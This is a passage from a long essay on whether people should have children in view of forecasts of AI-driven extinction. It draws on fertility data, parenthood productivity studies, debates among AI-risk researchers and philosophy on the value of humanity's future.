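The results depend mostly on how old the woman was when she froze her eggs. *No guarantees*, a review of the evidence, gives these figures from a New York clinic for women who later tried to use them:

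| Age when first freezing eggs | Had a live birth |
|---|---|
| Under 38 | 51% |
| 38 to 40 | 34% |
| 41 or older | 23% |

No eggs frozen at age 44 or later produced a baby. Time in storage made no difference, so a woman who freezes her eggs at 33 can wait several years for better forecasts without the eggs getting worse, though the rest of her body will be older when she becomes pregnant.

Having more frozen eggs also improves the chance of a baby. *The effects of age, mature oocyte number, and cycle number* (Druckenmiller Cascante, Grifo and colleagues, 2024) found that 43% of patients had a baby or an ongoing pregnancy, rising to more than 70% of those who had thawed at least 20 mature eggs frozen at a younger age. *Freezing First* (Klein, Conway and colleagues, 2025) reported an overall rate of 70% at a clinic that specialises in egg freezing, with 58% for patients with one to nine eggs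 and 82% for those with more than 20. These figures also include ongoing pregnancies, and some of the researchers work for the clinic. Dexeus Mujer's *What the science says* cites a review of studies covering 8,750 women, which found a much lower rate of 28%, rising to about 52% for eggs frozen before 35.

Only about 11% of the women in that review came back to use their eggs. In the Netherlands, 12.3% of women who had frozen eggs or embryos returned within five years and 25.5% within ten, according to *Outcomes of female fertility preservation with cryopreservation of oocytes or embryos*, which includes women who froze them before cancer treatment. Some of the others will have conceived without help, and some were probably still waiting.

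For a woman aged 38 to 40 who relied entirely on frozen eggs, a 34% chance of having a child would cut the value of waiting out a 10% risk from 9.0 to 3.1, compared with 8.8 for having a child now. Her real chance is somewhat better because she might conceive without the frozen eggs, and 8.8 is too high because it assumes that she can conceive immediately. Even so, a ten-year delay has a substantial downside with frozen eggs. With a 70% risk over the next three years, waiting is still better, at 1.0 against −0.1. Egg freezing is therefore most useful to women who are young enough for it to work well, and to those who expect to know much more within a few years.

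### Should parents act on a guess?

All of this relies on probabilities that nobody can check. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put his p(doom) at 10–20%, but it doesn't give a time period. He also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This uncertainty could be a reason to leave AI out of the decision altogether, as Dario Amodei in effect advised in *The AI Doc*.

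Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion while taking the forecasts seriously. He thinks people should live normally even if they believe that doom is likely and fairly near. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for it will find that stressful long before it arrives. Living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a month, but not for years. He recalls that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts during the Cold War because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He says it still makes sense to have children, except for a very small number of people whose work on AI risk is unusually important.

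Mowshowitz's advice about savings is easier to accept than his advice about children. He tells worried readers to keep saving for retirement partly because, in an emergency, an American can empty the account for a 10% penalty plus tax. Having a child can't be undone, and a decision to wait may not be reversible either, so a couple can't settle the question by keeping their options open. Mowshowitz has to rely on his other claim, that children make their parents' world better even if it then ends. That claim is much more plausible for people who want children than for people who don't.

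He was also writing in 2023, when the most extreme forecasts he had seen gave a high chance of doom within the decade. He argued that even those forecasts left enough time for people to suffer the consequences of reckless choices. A person who accepts Williams's estimate expects much less time.

Another writer, who works indirectly on reducing AI risk, has argued that the danger is probably too small to justify changing a life plan. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, but says this could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The writer divided Ord's figure by five, to get 2%, because long-range forecasts are so unreliable. By comparison, an American has about a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a 1.5% chance of dying from an opioid overdose. The writer knew people who had died of overdoses, but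 still didn't think it would have been reasonable for their parents to worry about heroin when deciding whether to have a child.

A reader pointed out that this shows only that the risk might be low, not that people should keep their plans if it is high. Dividing by five is also an odd way to be humble, because someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of *surviving* could apply the same rule and cut that to 2%. The writer admitted that the rule can't work for every possible outcome at once, but then the only reason to apply it to extinction rather than survival is a prior belief that extinction is unlikely.

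That belief has some historical support. Julia Wise notes that many groups have wrongly expected the world to end, and says she doesn't want to be a crackpot who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal future. This record of failed predictions is a good reason to be suspicious of confident dates. It is weaker evidence that extinction won't happen, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

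A couple can ask how high the risk would have to be to change their minds, and whether any estimate they take seriously is that high. They may not need to decide which forecaster to believe. If they want a child and expect to enjoy the early years, they would probably make the same choice whether the risk over the next decade was 1% or 30%. If they are already ambivalent, or would spend those years terrified, the difference could change their choice.

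## Should people who work on AI risk forgo children for the work?

Zvi Mowshowitz advised worried people to go on having children, except for a very small number whose work on AI risk is unusually important. Someone in that group might want a child and expect to be a happy parent, but still think the hours a child takes would be better spent trying to keep everybody alive, including other people's children.

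### Ambition and motive

Oliver Habryka and Anna Salamon debated this on a video call. Habryka runs the forum where much of the early discussion of AI and children took place, and Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. The organisers did not record the call because the subject was delicate, but the announcement, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, summarises both positions.

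Habryka thinks reducing existential risk will take ambitious plans on a global scale. His sense is that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children, and become much less free to change plans or experiment.

Salamon suspects that almost everyone has a basic desire for children, though many people are barely aware of it at 20, and that most people are more likely to do sincere work if they go along with it. She thinks sincere work achieves far more than "fake" activity, in which people claim one purpose but act on other motives, especially in a field as confusing as AI risk. She considers most human activity fake in this sense. A man might say that he works on AI risk when nearly all his small daily choices come from wanting to keep his fear at bay, or to feel important.

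So Habryka is mainly worried about how much parents attempt, and Salamon about whether the work is any good. If a parent works 20% fewer hours, each remaining hour has to be 25% more useful to make up for it, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A researcher who had been working mostly out of panic might improve that much, but it is a lot to expect of one who was already doing well.

Neither of them offered much evidence in the announcement, and Salamon's claim is especially hard to test because people are bad at knowing their own motives. One parent in the discussion said that having children had made them more motivated to work on the risk, but less able to give up income or move to another country. Another participant argued for childlessness, saying that losing half of your people to childcare is a pretty big deal when you have 15 to 30 years to stop the world from ending.

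### Lists of successful people

A reader of the announcement asked for data instead of hunches. In reply, someone compiled a list of very successful women and found that 26% had no children, compared with about 15% of American women. Another reader found it encouraging that the gap wasn't larger.

It is actually quite a big difference. Childless women are over-represented on the list by a factor of 26/15, or 1.73, while mothers are under-represented, at 74/85, or 0.87. Dividing one by the other gives

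0.87 / 1.73 = 0.50

so mothers were about half as likely to make the list. Habryka's own guess in the comments was that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%. He thought the effect on men was probably weaker and was much less sure about it.

But the list doesn't show that having children *caused* the difference. Successful women are mostly well educated, and well-educated women may have fewer children whether or not they go on to succeed. If 22% of comparable women were childless (an invented figure), mothers would be only about 20% less likely to make the list. Some women may also have stayed childless because their careers were already going well, and some on the list may have children later.

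Habryka also looked at a collection of biographies of famous scientists. About 27% of them had never married, compared with 15% of the population. He used marriage as a stand-in for having children. The comparison is a poor guide to modern life, because marriage used to affect men and women very differently. The agronomist Norman Borlaug travelled the world while his wife brought up their children. The mathematician Sophie Germain, like many of the few women who became influential before the 20th century, never married.

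Other participants pointed to famous parents, such as Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates. One had expected great scientists and builders to be childless, and became much keener on having children after learning otherwise. That conclusion was too hasty, because about 85% of people have children. Even if parenthood halved a person's chance of success, roughly three quarters of successful people would still be parents.

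### Better evidence

One participant suggested studying people with fertility problems, because they didn't choose childlessness out of devotion to their jobs. Economists have done something very similar.

Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen (2017), in *Can Women Have Children and a Career?*, used Danish records of childless women who had IVF. Whether a treatment works is partly luck, and in these records success did not depend on how the woman's career had been going. Comparing women whose first treatment succeeded with those whose first treatment failed is therefore close to an experiment. Many women in the second group had a child later, so the economists adjusted for that. They found that having children caused a large and lasting drop in women's earnings, mainly through lower hourly pay.

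*Is There Really a Child Penalty in the Long Run?* (2024), by the same three economists, followed women for longer and found that the loss in earnings was large just after the birth but gradually disappeared and eventually became a gain. This should reassure a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2050, but not one who expects it in 2028, because she thinks only the years just after the birth will count.

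Earnings are also a crude measure of achievement. A woman whose treatment has failed may be grieving, which could hurt her work and make motherhood seem to reduce earnings less than it does. This is partly an advantage for Salamon's argument, which concerns people who want a child and go without, but trying and failing to conceive is a different experience from deciding not to try.

Having children reduces fathers' earnings far less than mothers'. *Children and Gender Inequality* (Kleven, Landais and Søgaard, 2019) tracked Danish earnings before and after a first birth. Men's earnings hardly changed, while women's fell sharply and stayed about 20% behind men's. The later IVF study casts doubt on how long that gap lasts, but not on the large initial loss for mothers.

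Publication records measure something closer to AI safety researchers' work. For *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,064 academics in computer science, history and business in the United States and Canada, and matched their answers to their publications. Mothers published less in the short term, which explained most of the gap in output between men and women. Yet parents overall published slightly more than people without children, and the drop in mothers' output seems to have shrunk over time.

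*Parenthood and productivity of highly skilled labor* (Krapf, Ursprung and Zimmermann, 2017) found no general link between motherhood and low output among nearly 10,000 economists. But becoming a mother before 30 or while unmarried seemed to reduce a woman's output. Men without tenure published more after becoming fathers.

Both studies probably understate how much having a child reduces research output, because people who left research after having one are missing or under-represented. Counting papers also doesn't capture the loss of ambition that Habryka was worried about, since a professor can give up on a risky project that might have been their most important work and still publish as much as before.

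His guess of 40% may be about right for a mother's first years, but there is little support for it over a whole career, and less for fathers. But a father's output may hold up because someone else is looking after the baby, and if that person also works on AI risk, the field loses her hours instead of his. Some couples both have intense careers, but participants in the debate struggled to think of many who had also made historic contributions, except for those who worked on the same project, like the Curies.

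### What kind of emergency is it?

Salamon made a more general argument in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). Various people had told her that they were putting parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. She proposed two tests for when this makes sense.

Whether a sacrifice helps the work depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do. Skipping sleep gets more done in the next five hours but less over a year. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly take a mind-numbing second job, because they know exactly how the money will help. When nobody has a good plan, it is usually better to protect the things that make a person generally capable, such as health, friendships, curiosity and broad skills.

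Salamon thought AI risk failed the second test. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty, but her view depended less on the date than on the lack of a good map. For all she knew, many people who were burning themselves out might have helped at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. She was "actively not excited" about people shelving their romantic and reproductive goals because of AI. She feared that when people try to set aside their deepest goals, they damage their capacity to care about anything. She admitted this was probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

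Forecast dates have moved much closer since she wrote. The field's understanding of what needs to be done may not have improved as much. Evan Hubinger said in September 2026 that his company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. But an individual can have a clear job even when the field has no overall plan. For example, someone who has to finish testing a model before its release knows quite well what an extra month of work would achieve.

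Her first test also creates a problem for anyone who wants to give up children permanently. If the decisive period is the next two years, a 28-year-old can work as hard as possible now and have a child at 30. If it is the next thirty years, she would have to treat most of her adult life as an emergency, which almost nobody can do well. Giving up children permanently makes most sense for people between these two cases, who expect the crisis to last about as long as their fertility, and for a 41-year-old, who may not be able to wait even two years.

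### How much can the work demand?

Long before the debate involved AI, people argued that it was wrong to spend so much on a child. Kaufman (2013), in *OK to Have Kids?*, responds to the philosopher Stuart Rachels, who argued that having a child is immoral because raising one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars that would do far more good as famine relief. Rachels was applying Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give up luxuries to save strangers' lives. Bierson (2021), in *Children and Opportunity Costs*, dismisses worries about a child's carbon emissions but finds an argument like Rachels's much more convincing, because he expects he could have done a lot of good by staying single.

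Brian Tomasik, in *The Cost of Kids*, put the total at $300,000 or more in 2012 dollars. He allowed about $150,000 for living costs, $60,000 for college and $100,000 for time, on the assumption that the chores take five hours a week for 19 years and that each hour is worth $30. Those hours add up to

5 × 52 × 19 = 4,940

or about two and a half years of full-time work. Tomasik added that the price could run to millions for somebody who would otherwise have become a chief executive. He also noted that there may be no significant cost in time if the hours come out of a parent's existing leisure.

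For work on AI risk, the same reasoning gives much more alarming results. Suppose that 1,000 people working for ten years would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. One person's share of that is 1 in 100,000. If having a child cost that person a tenth of their work, the chance of extinction would rise by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths.

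The inputs are invented, but they aren't wildly optimistic, and a researcher who believes them would find it hard to dismiss 8,000 deaths. But the same calculation applies to other uses of time. A two-week holiday is 1/260 of ten years' work, so it would count as causing about 300 deaths, and friendships, hobbies and weddings would count as causing more.

Holidays are easy to defend because people who never rest do bad work, and the same defence may apply to having a child for someone who badly wants one. The calculation is also easily reversed. If parenthood made the researcher a tenth *more* useful, remaining childless would lead to 8,000 more deaths, and the researcher would have a duty to have a child. Studies of professors and of Danish earnings can't show how parenthood would affect a particular person's productivity nearly well enough to justify a duty either to have a child or to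 forgo one.

Most people also think that morality leaves them some room for their own lives, even while strangers are dying. Jeff Kaufman made a similar point in his answer to Rachels, saying that everyone should have some budget for things that are important to them. He and his wife, Julia Wise, belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. According to The Politic's *Sharing the Future*, Wise thought in her twenties that it would be "ethically wrong" to spend money on a child rather than donate to charity. But she had always wanted to be a mother. The Life You Can Save's *Giving Cheerfully* recounts that planning not to have children made her bitter, until the rest of her life looked more like an obligation than a joy.

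To solve the problem, Kaufman set aside the estimated cost of raising a child out of his salary and told her she could spend it on anything except charity. She realised at once that she wanted a child more than anything else. They now have three children, and gave away $400,000 in a single year.

Money is easier to set aside for a purpose than time. In the discussion of *Why do so few EAs and Rationalists have children?* (Griffes, 2021), one father argued that childcare doesn't necessarily compete with professional work, because it is a different kind of effort. Wise replied that the time still has to come from somewhere. She told readers to imagine a normal workday, then the same day while also fetching snacks, settling disputes and looking for somebody's shoes.

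Another effective altruist wanted children at least as much as Wise did. She used to do her homework next to playgrounds so that she could watch the children. After she decided not to have any so that she could have more impact, she felt horrible whenever she saw a child, and she said this was the closest she had ever come to giving up on altruism. Eventually she accepted that her willpower would break at some point and began planning for a baby. She stopped wanting children after she babysat for three families and found out how hard it is to get a child to bed.

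Salamon's theory fits the first half of her story very well but not the second, because a desire that basic shouldn't disappear after some babysitting. She nevertheless argued in *Having children is not the most effective way to improve the world* that people who have the drive to have children probably can't change it, and that people should follow their wishes without moral pressure either way. One reader objected that having a child is among the biggest ethical decisions anyone makes, so it is strange to exempt it from ethical argument.

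A researcher can reasonably count the lost work as a reason, even a serious one, not to have children. But someone who wants a child as much as Wise did would be making a very large sacrifice for a benefit that might not exist, and people aren't normally morally obliged to do that. For someone indifferent to having children, the work may well be a good enough reason not to.

### Childlessness as a badge

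A community can make parents feel that they have let it down, even if nobody has a duty to forgo children. The Politic reports that Bernadette Young, a doctor married to the philosopher Toby Ord, was pregnant when she read dismissive remarks by effective altruists about how much productivity parents lose. For a while before that, she had believed that her commitment to doing good ruled out having a child. She and Ord decided to have one after agreeing that they could afford it on top of the donations they had pledged.

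The movement seems to have relatively few parents. A participant in Griffes's discussion cited a survey of readers of a blog popular with its members, and about 24% of respondents had children. But the average respondent was only 33. More than half of those over 40 were parents, while about 85% of American women over 40 have had a child. Education, income and the price of housing around San Francisco could explain much of the difference, and parents may be harder to spot because they go to fewer meetups.

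Nobody in that discussion defended childlessness as a rule, and one participant said it wasn't one of the movement's positions. He favoured people having children in general but was averse to having them himself, because of the cost and because he saw better ways to improve the future.

Tomasik thinks that requiring members to be childless would surely keep people out. It would also be a terrible test of dedication, because it would reward people for their preferences. He has never wanted children and had a vasectomy in 2012, so staying childless was very easy for him, but it would have devastated Wise.

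A norm of forgoing children for the work could easily waste the time it was meant to save. The couple in *Kids or no kids*, who both care a lot about their impact, spent hundreds of hours deciding whether to have a child. They narrowly decided to have one, and were very happy with the result when their son was four months old.

One participant in the debate between Habryka and Salamon thought that people fail to separate two claims. The first is that children probably take time away from other big projects. The second is that whether a person has children is nobody else's business, and that pressure against having them does harm. In the participant's view, people who feel strongly about the second claim tend to deny the first, though both could be true.

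### Do people without children have less at stake?

In early 2026, by contrast, Elon Musk responded to a newspaper profile of Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the values of Anthropic's AI models, by writing that people without children "lack a stake in the future". Askell answered that this depends on how much someone cares about people in general compared with their own relatives. She said she intends to have children but already feels a strong personal stake because she cares about people thriving even if they are unrelated to her. Musk replied that she couldn't understand his point until she had a child, just as someone who has never experienced true love cannot understand it.

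Singal (2026) quotes the exchange in *Elon Musk, Standpoint Epistemologist* and compares Musk's claim to the habit, more common on the left, of telling opponents that they lack the identity needed to have an opinion. Arc's *The Population Panic Then and Now* sides with Askell and accuses Musk of a profound lack of moral concern. Musk had made the claim before. The Independent reported that he wrote "Yup" in reply to posts arguing that democracy probably can't last unless only parents can vote.

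Some parents say that having children changed how they think about catastrophe. Before Wise had hers, she could tell herself that a nuclear war might not be so bad, since nobody would be left to feel sad about it. Afterwards she couldn't, because she thought of a particular child. But a parent who responded to *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* said that parenthood hadn't lengthened their time horizons, and had if anything made them more open to charity that helps people right away. The same parent offered to change their mind if anyone had studied altruistic behaviour before and after people had children. Such a study would be a better test than Musk's.

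Musk's claim is most plausible for dangers a century away, when a childless person will be dead and a parent may have great-grandchildren. It makes little sense for the near-term forecasts that frighten people now. If AI kills everyone in the next decade, a childless 30-year-old will lose about fifty years of life and many friends. David Krueger has no children and fears AI, while Musk and Sam Altman are both fathers and are competing to build it.

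## Does having children keep its point if humanity may end soon?

Someone with no important work to protect can still wonder what the point of having a child would be if everyone will be dead in twenty years. The person who asked the AI forum whether it was too late to have children worried that even if the children's short lives were happy, their happiness would be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning".

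Whether a child's happiness is false and whether it is meaningless are separate worries. Happiness is false if it rests on a mistake, like the happiness of a man who doesn't know that his wife is about to leave him. A seven-year-old who is happy because she expects to become a vet may be mistaken in this way. But most of what makes seven-year-olds happy doesn't depend on predictions. A girl jumping in a puddle isn't wrong about anything, however long she has to live. As for meaning, one parent on the forum wrote that if some notion of it rules out celebrating anyone's happiness, we should replace that notion with a better one.

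The worry about meaning is harder to answer. One participant pointed out that every life ends and that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so if an ending made things meaningless, nothing would ever have had meaning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any ending makes life meaningless, but it doesn't show that a near one is harmless, especially for the parents, who would know about it.

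### The asteroid and the empty nurseries

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) examines how much of what people care about depends on others living after them. He asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Although the asteroid wouldn't shorten our lives, Scheffler thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what we now do.

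Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in sparing large numbers of people over a long period, so a researcher would have little reason to carry on. He thinks people would probably also be less motivated to have children if they knew the children would die no later than thirty days after their parents.

This guess is surprising because those children would live far longer than the ones in the worst AI forecasts. If a woman had a daughter at 30 and died at 80, her daughter would then be 50. If people would hesitate to have a child who would get fifty good years, they can't be thinking only about whether her life would be long enough to be worth living.

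Part of the dismay is horror that everyone we love will die violently. Scheffler removes that part with a second scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but James's characters still sink into apathy, lose interest even in sex, and lavish attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but he finds it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that other people go on living after we die.

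Scheffler then notes that everyone now alive will die fairly soon and we don't treat this as a crisis, whereas the end of all births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on caring about things while knowing that we will die, but would struggle to do so if we knew that humanity was about to die out.

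He also thinks we want humanity to have a future, not just to believe it has one. Suppose a powerful being could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that made us falsely believe in one. We wouldn't think these equally good, since the drug would only make our activities *seem* to matter. Parents who expect doom and tell their daughter that she will be a vet are giving her something like the drug, though she can enjoy the puddle without believing she has a future.

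### Would people really give up?

Scheffler published the lectures in 2013 as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from other philosophers. Susan Wolf doubted that the despair would be justified. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepted that the news would be disorienting at first but saw no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to make beautiful things, gain wisdom and help one another.

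Scheffler and Wolf both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might be right to stop if the end were due soon after his own natural death. Wolf thinks he should still do his homework. She also suggests that personal relationships might become more important in a doomed world (Altshuler 2020, *The Significance of Future Generations*). If she is right, love for a child would keep its point longer than most things.

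Harry Frankfurt objected to Scheffler that we value some things for their own sake. A painter, for example, could find it enormously satisfying to make a marvellous picture even if nobody would be left to admire it. Roman Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that a person can still believe an activity is valuable but be unable to face the hard work it involves. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that the sea will submerge shortly after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a response to Scheffler.

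Altshuler's reply is a good one, but it works less well for caring for a baby. Looking after a newborn is hard, and a despairing parent might find it harder. But the painter is missing a future audience, while the parent is looking after a baby who is already there. Parents usually get up at night because their baby needs them, not because of humanity's long-run prospects.

Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, mostly disputed other parts of it. According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), he agreed that people would sincerely see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival than their own, though he suggested that this concern might ultimately be egoistic. He also rejected Scheffler's claim that immortals would find nothing valuable because their time would not be scarce. Kolodny's answer, as Lerner (2015) reports in *Death and the Afterlife*, is that even immortals have to worry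 about deadlines, since they can miss a unique and fleeting chance and regret it for ever. A daughter's third year is such a chance, because it lasts twelve months however long the family has left.

Making the value of one generation's lives depend on the next raises a deeper problem. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston argues that a future full of miserable or worthless lives wouldn't reassure anyone, so Scheffler seems to need later generations whose own lives have value. Johnston suspects that this would turn the human future into a kind of Ponzi scheme. The last generation's lives would lack value because nobody would come after it. The generation before would have only worthless lives to look forward to, so its lives would lack value too, and so on back to us. Since there will be a last generation sooner or later, nobody's life would ever have had a point.

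The solution is to accept that at least some lives are worthwhile even if no one lives after them. Scheffler can accept this, because he never claims that *everything* depends on the future. He and his critics disagree mostly about how much does. Gray (2017) sides with the critics in *Scheffler's “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, arguing that value and meaning might robustly survive both scenarios. None of them has much evidence about what people would do. Berel Dov Lerner complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research, and adds that he himself would respond to the asteroid by taking great care of his safety.

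### What would be left of parenthood?

Even Scheffler thinks some things would keep their importance in a doomed world, including a good deal of family life. People would still want relief from severe pain, so it would still matter to comfort a child with an earache. Friendships and other close relationships would remain important, perhaps more so than now. Games might also keep their importance, because it never depended on the future. A hotel on a Monopoly board matters only within the game, so news of the end of the world wouldn't change its significance.

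Scheffler has doubts about whether games would keep their point if humanity were about to end, since pretending that something matters may be a relief only while other things really do. This is a reasonable worry about adults, but a four-year-old who pretends the sofa is a pirate ship isn't taking a break from more serious things.

If parents knew for certain that everyone would die in ten years, they could still love a child, look after her, make her laugh and find out what she was like. But they could not have grandchildren or leave any kind of legacy. Scheffler thinks that having people we love outlive us makes the future feel "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Children often provide this comfort, though he stresses that other relationships can too. Parents could not take this comfort from their children if the whole family were going to die on the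 same day.

Preparing a child for adulthood is a large part of raising one, and it would lose its point too. Parents save for college, insist on table manners and make their children practise spelling mostly for the sake of the adults those children will become. If the children will never reach adulthood, their parents could stop doing these things.

But a parent can't stop counting on the future and keep everything else about raising a child the same. Scheffler notes that friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and that if they lost confidence in those, the friendship might change too. A father who teaches his son carpentry enjoys the afternoon partly because the boy is getting better at it. Simone de Beauvoir, whom Altshuler discusses alongside Scheffler, went further and thought every project needs other people who are free to carry it on. A child is the most obvious person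 to do that, and a parent who wants one mainly for this reason would lose a great deal if humanity ended soon.

How much of the point of having a child would remain therefore depends on why the couple want one. Couples who want to know and love a child would lose much less than those who want descendants.

### When the end is only possible

Most people in this debate don't think extinction is certain. This matters because Scheffler's scenarios depend on the end being certain. He says he knows human life could end suddenly at any time but normally takes for granted that it won't, so the mere possibility evidently doesn't destroy his confidence.

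He doesn't say how large a chance would. One way to think about it is that the value of preparing a child for adulthood falls in proportion to her chance of getting there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of spelling practice costs a child 1 point of enjoyment now and will be worth 3 points to her as an adult:

10% risk before she grows up: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

50% risk: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

70% risk: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

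The practice is worthwhile in the first two cases but falls narrowly short in the third. Even a parent who thinks humanity's chances of survival are no better than even should teach their child to spell, but might reasonably drop things with a smaller benefit, such as a second hour of piano. Julia Wise takes a similar approach, combining ordinary school with extra travel.

The Cold War was one real but imperfect test of how people behave when extinction is possible. In 1961 the political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued that nuclear war would destroy the meaning of life as well as life itself. He thought people try to overcome death by leaving something behind, and that a nuclear war would break the "unbroken chain" of generations that lets them do so. Americans weren't noticeably put off having children, and had more than four million babies a year from 1954 to 1964, during the tensest years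 of the Cold War. But many may not have believed that a war would end humanity. As Altshuler recounts, *Life* and *Time* ran cheerful stories in 1961 about families leaving their shelters a few days after an attack to rebuild.

### Hope without optimism

An optimist expects things to go well, but a person can hope for something they think unlikely, as long as they think it possible and let that possibility affect what they do. So a couple who put the chance of extinction at 70% can hope that humanity survives without being optimists.

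The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes an extreme case in *Radical Hope* (2006), a study of the Crow people. After the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved onto a reservation, their chief Plenty Coups said that nothing happened any more. Lear takes him to mean that the acts that had made sense of Crow life, such as striking an enemy with a coup-stick, no longer counted as anything. Plenty Coups still hoped that his people would find a good way to live. Lear calls this hope radical because it aims at something good that the person hoping cannot yet understand.

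Radical hope is a better answer to the fear that AI will end the familiar world than to the fear that it will end humanity. Lear's book suggests that the blogger who expected the familiar world to vanish could still hope for a good life for his children, in a form he couldn't picture. Lear also writes about Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who was raising her grandchildren in a world she said she did not understand. She could raise them because the Crow had survived. Radical hope requires that there be people left for whom things could turn out well, which extinction rules out.

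Plenty Coups also differed from prospective parents in that he was hoping on behalf of people who already existed and had to live somehow. Mara van der Lugt, in *Begetting* (2024), asks what it means to create someone new, and objects to treating this as a question about what the parents want. Parents decide, for someone who cannot be consulted, that life is worth living. In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) she defends people who act without expecting to succeed, and thinks the real danger is fatalism. But if parents hope in vain, the disappointment falls on their child as well as on them, whereas an activist's disappointment falls mostly on the activist.

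Hope alone can't justify a risk to someone else. A surgeon's hope that an operation will work gives the patient no reason to have it. The patient wants to know how likely it is to work and what happens if it doesn't. The same applies to having a child. If her life would be good even if it ended early, as Wise believes, her parents don't need hope to justify having her. If an early end would make her life terrible, her parents' hope doesn't improve her small chance of escaping it.

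Hope is more useful after the child is born. The forum questioner expected to mourn the children from the first day, and a child whose parents did that would probably have a worse childhood, however long it lasted. A person with no hope therefore has a reason to hesitate that a hopeful person with the same p(doom) doesn't have.

Most people may keep hope more easily than philosophers suppose. Lerner isn't sure that people in the infertile world would despair, because people turn to religion when reason leaves no room for hope. He cites a line from the Talmud about not giving up hope of mercy even with a sword at one's neck. Michael Cholbi argues that hope for humanity's continuation can be rational even for someone who doesn't accept Scheffler's view of what makes things valuable.

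### Lewis and the bomb

Wise ends her essay on raising children with a passage by C. S. Lewis from 1948. If an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, Lewis wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things" when it came, such as praying, working, playing tennis, bathing the children and chatting to friends over a pint. He didn't want them huddled together like frightened sheep.

Wise finds this useful, but she doesn't think it does justice to the need to try hard to avert futures in which everyone dies. Lewis couldn't have stopped a bomb by giving up tennis, but some of Wise's readers work on AI and might be able to help prevent such a future.

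One reader was confident that Lewis would also have supported preventing a nuclear war. Another reader and his girlfriend would like children. He thought the passage suited him well because he didn't expect his own work to make a difference to AI. He compared himself to someone playing a game that will probably end soon. He would have no moves in a different game, so he might as well keep playing this one.

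Lewis's advice is good for people whose fear has stopped them from doing what they would otherwise do. But his example of bathing the children is about children who already exist and need care whatever happens, whereas having a child exposes a new person to the bomb. His advice gives a couple who want children a reason not to decide out of dread. It doesn't answer van der Lugt, and it gives people who don't want children no reason to change their minds.

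### Do people stop having children because they feel powerless?

*Cultivating agency*, by the writer Nadia Asparouhova, offers a different explanation of why some people lose interest in the future. She noticed that several social movements unintentionally lead their members away from having children. Her examples are the climate movement, effective altruism and people worried about advanced AI. One member of the last group, an anonymous 23-year-old in Britain, had estimated a 41% chance that he would die because of AI within thirty years.

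Asparouhova attributes the difference between these movements and those that are keen on children to agency, meaning the belief that people can influence what happens to them. She thinks people who feel helpless see children as victims or a drain on resources, while those who believe that people solve problems see children as future problem solvers. She rejects the more obvious explanation, pessimism, because the American New Right is also pessimistic but keen on children. When she wrote, JD Vance and Blake Masters were running for the Senate on the theme of American decline. She also rejects selfishness as the explanation, since effective altruists care a great deal about everyone else.

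This fits the questioner who felt overwhelmed by the forecasts, but it doesn't fit many of the others. David Krueger has no children partly because of AI, but he also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which isn't how someone who feels helpless behaves. One participant in the forum discussion thought that a child would get in the way of their work on the risk. People only give up a child for the work if they believe it might succeed, so they feel more agency than Asparouhova's theory predicts. The reader who liked the Lewis passage, by contrast, felt unable to affect AI and wanted children anyway.

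Asparouhova partly anticipates this in a footnote, where she suggests that people worried about AI may have a strong sense of what the present generation can do and a weak sense of what future ones can. This answers the objection but changes the theory. In the revised version, people turn against having children when they think the children will arrive too late to help.

If the short timelines are right, a child born in 2026 will be about two when superintelligence arrives in 2028, too young to help align it. Asparouhova argues for having children because she thinks raising capable minds is humanity's only hope. That makes good sense for problems that last for generations, but it gives no reason to have a child to someone who expects the problem of AI to be settled within five years. She wants to teach people a greater sense of agency, but a researcher who learned it might put off having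 children for longer.

She also acknowledges that nobody has properly measured any of this, and would like someone to do so. Her one encouraging example is Israel, where the fertility rate was 2.9. Another writer had speculated that this was due to cohesion strengthened by hardship, which may be true, but cohesion isn't quite the same as agency.

### Is refusing children giving up on humanity?

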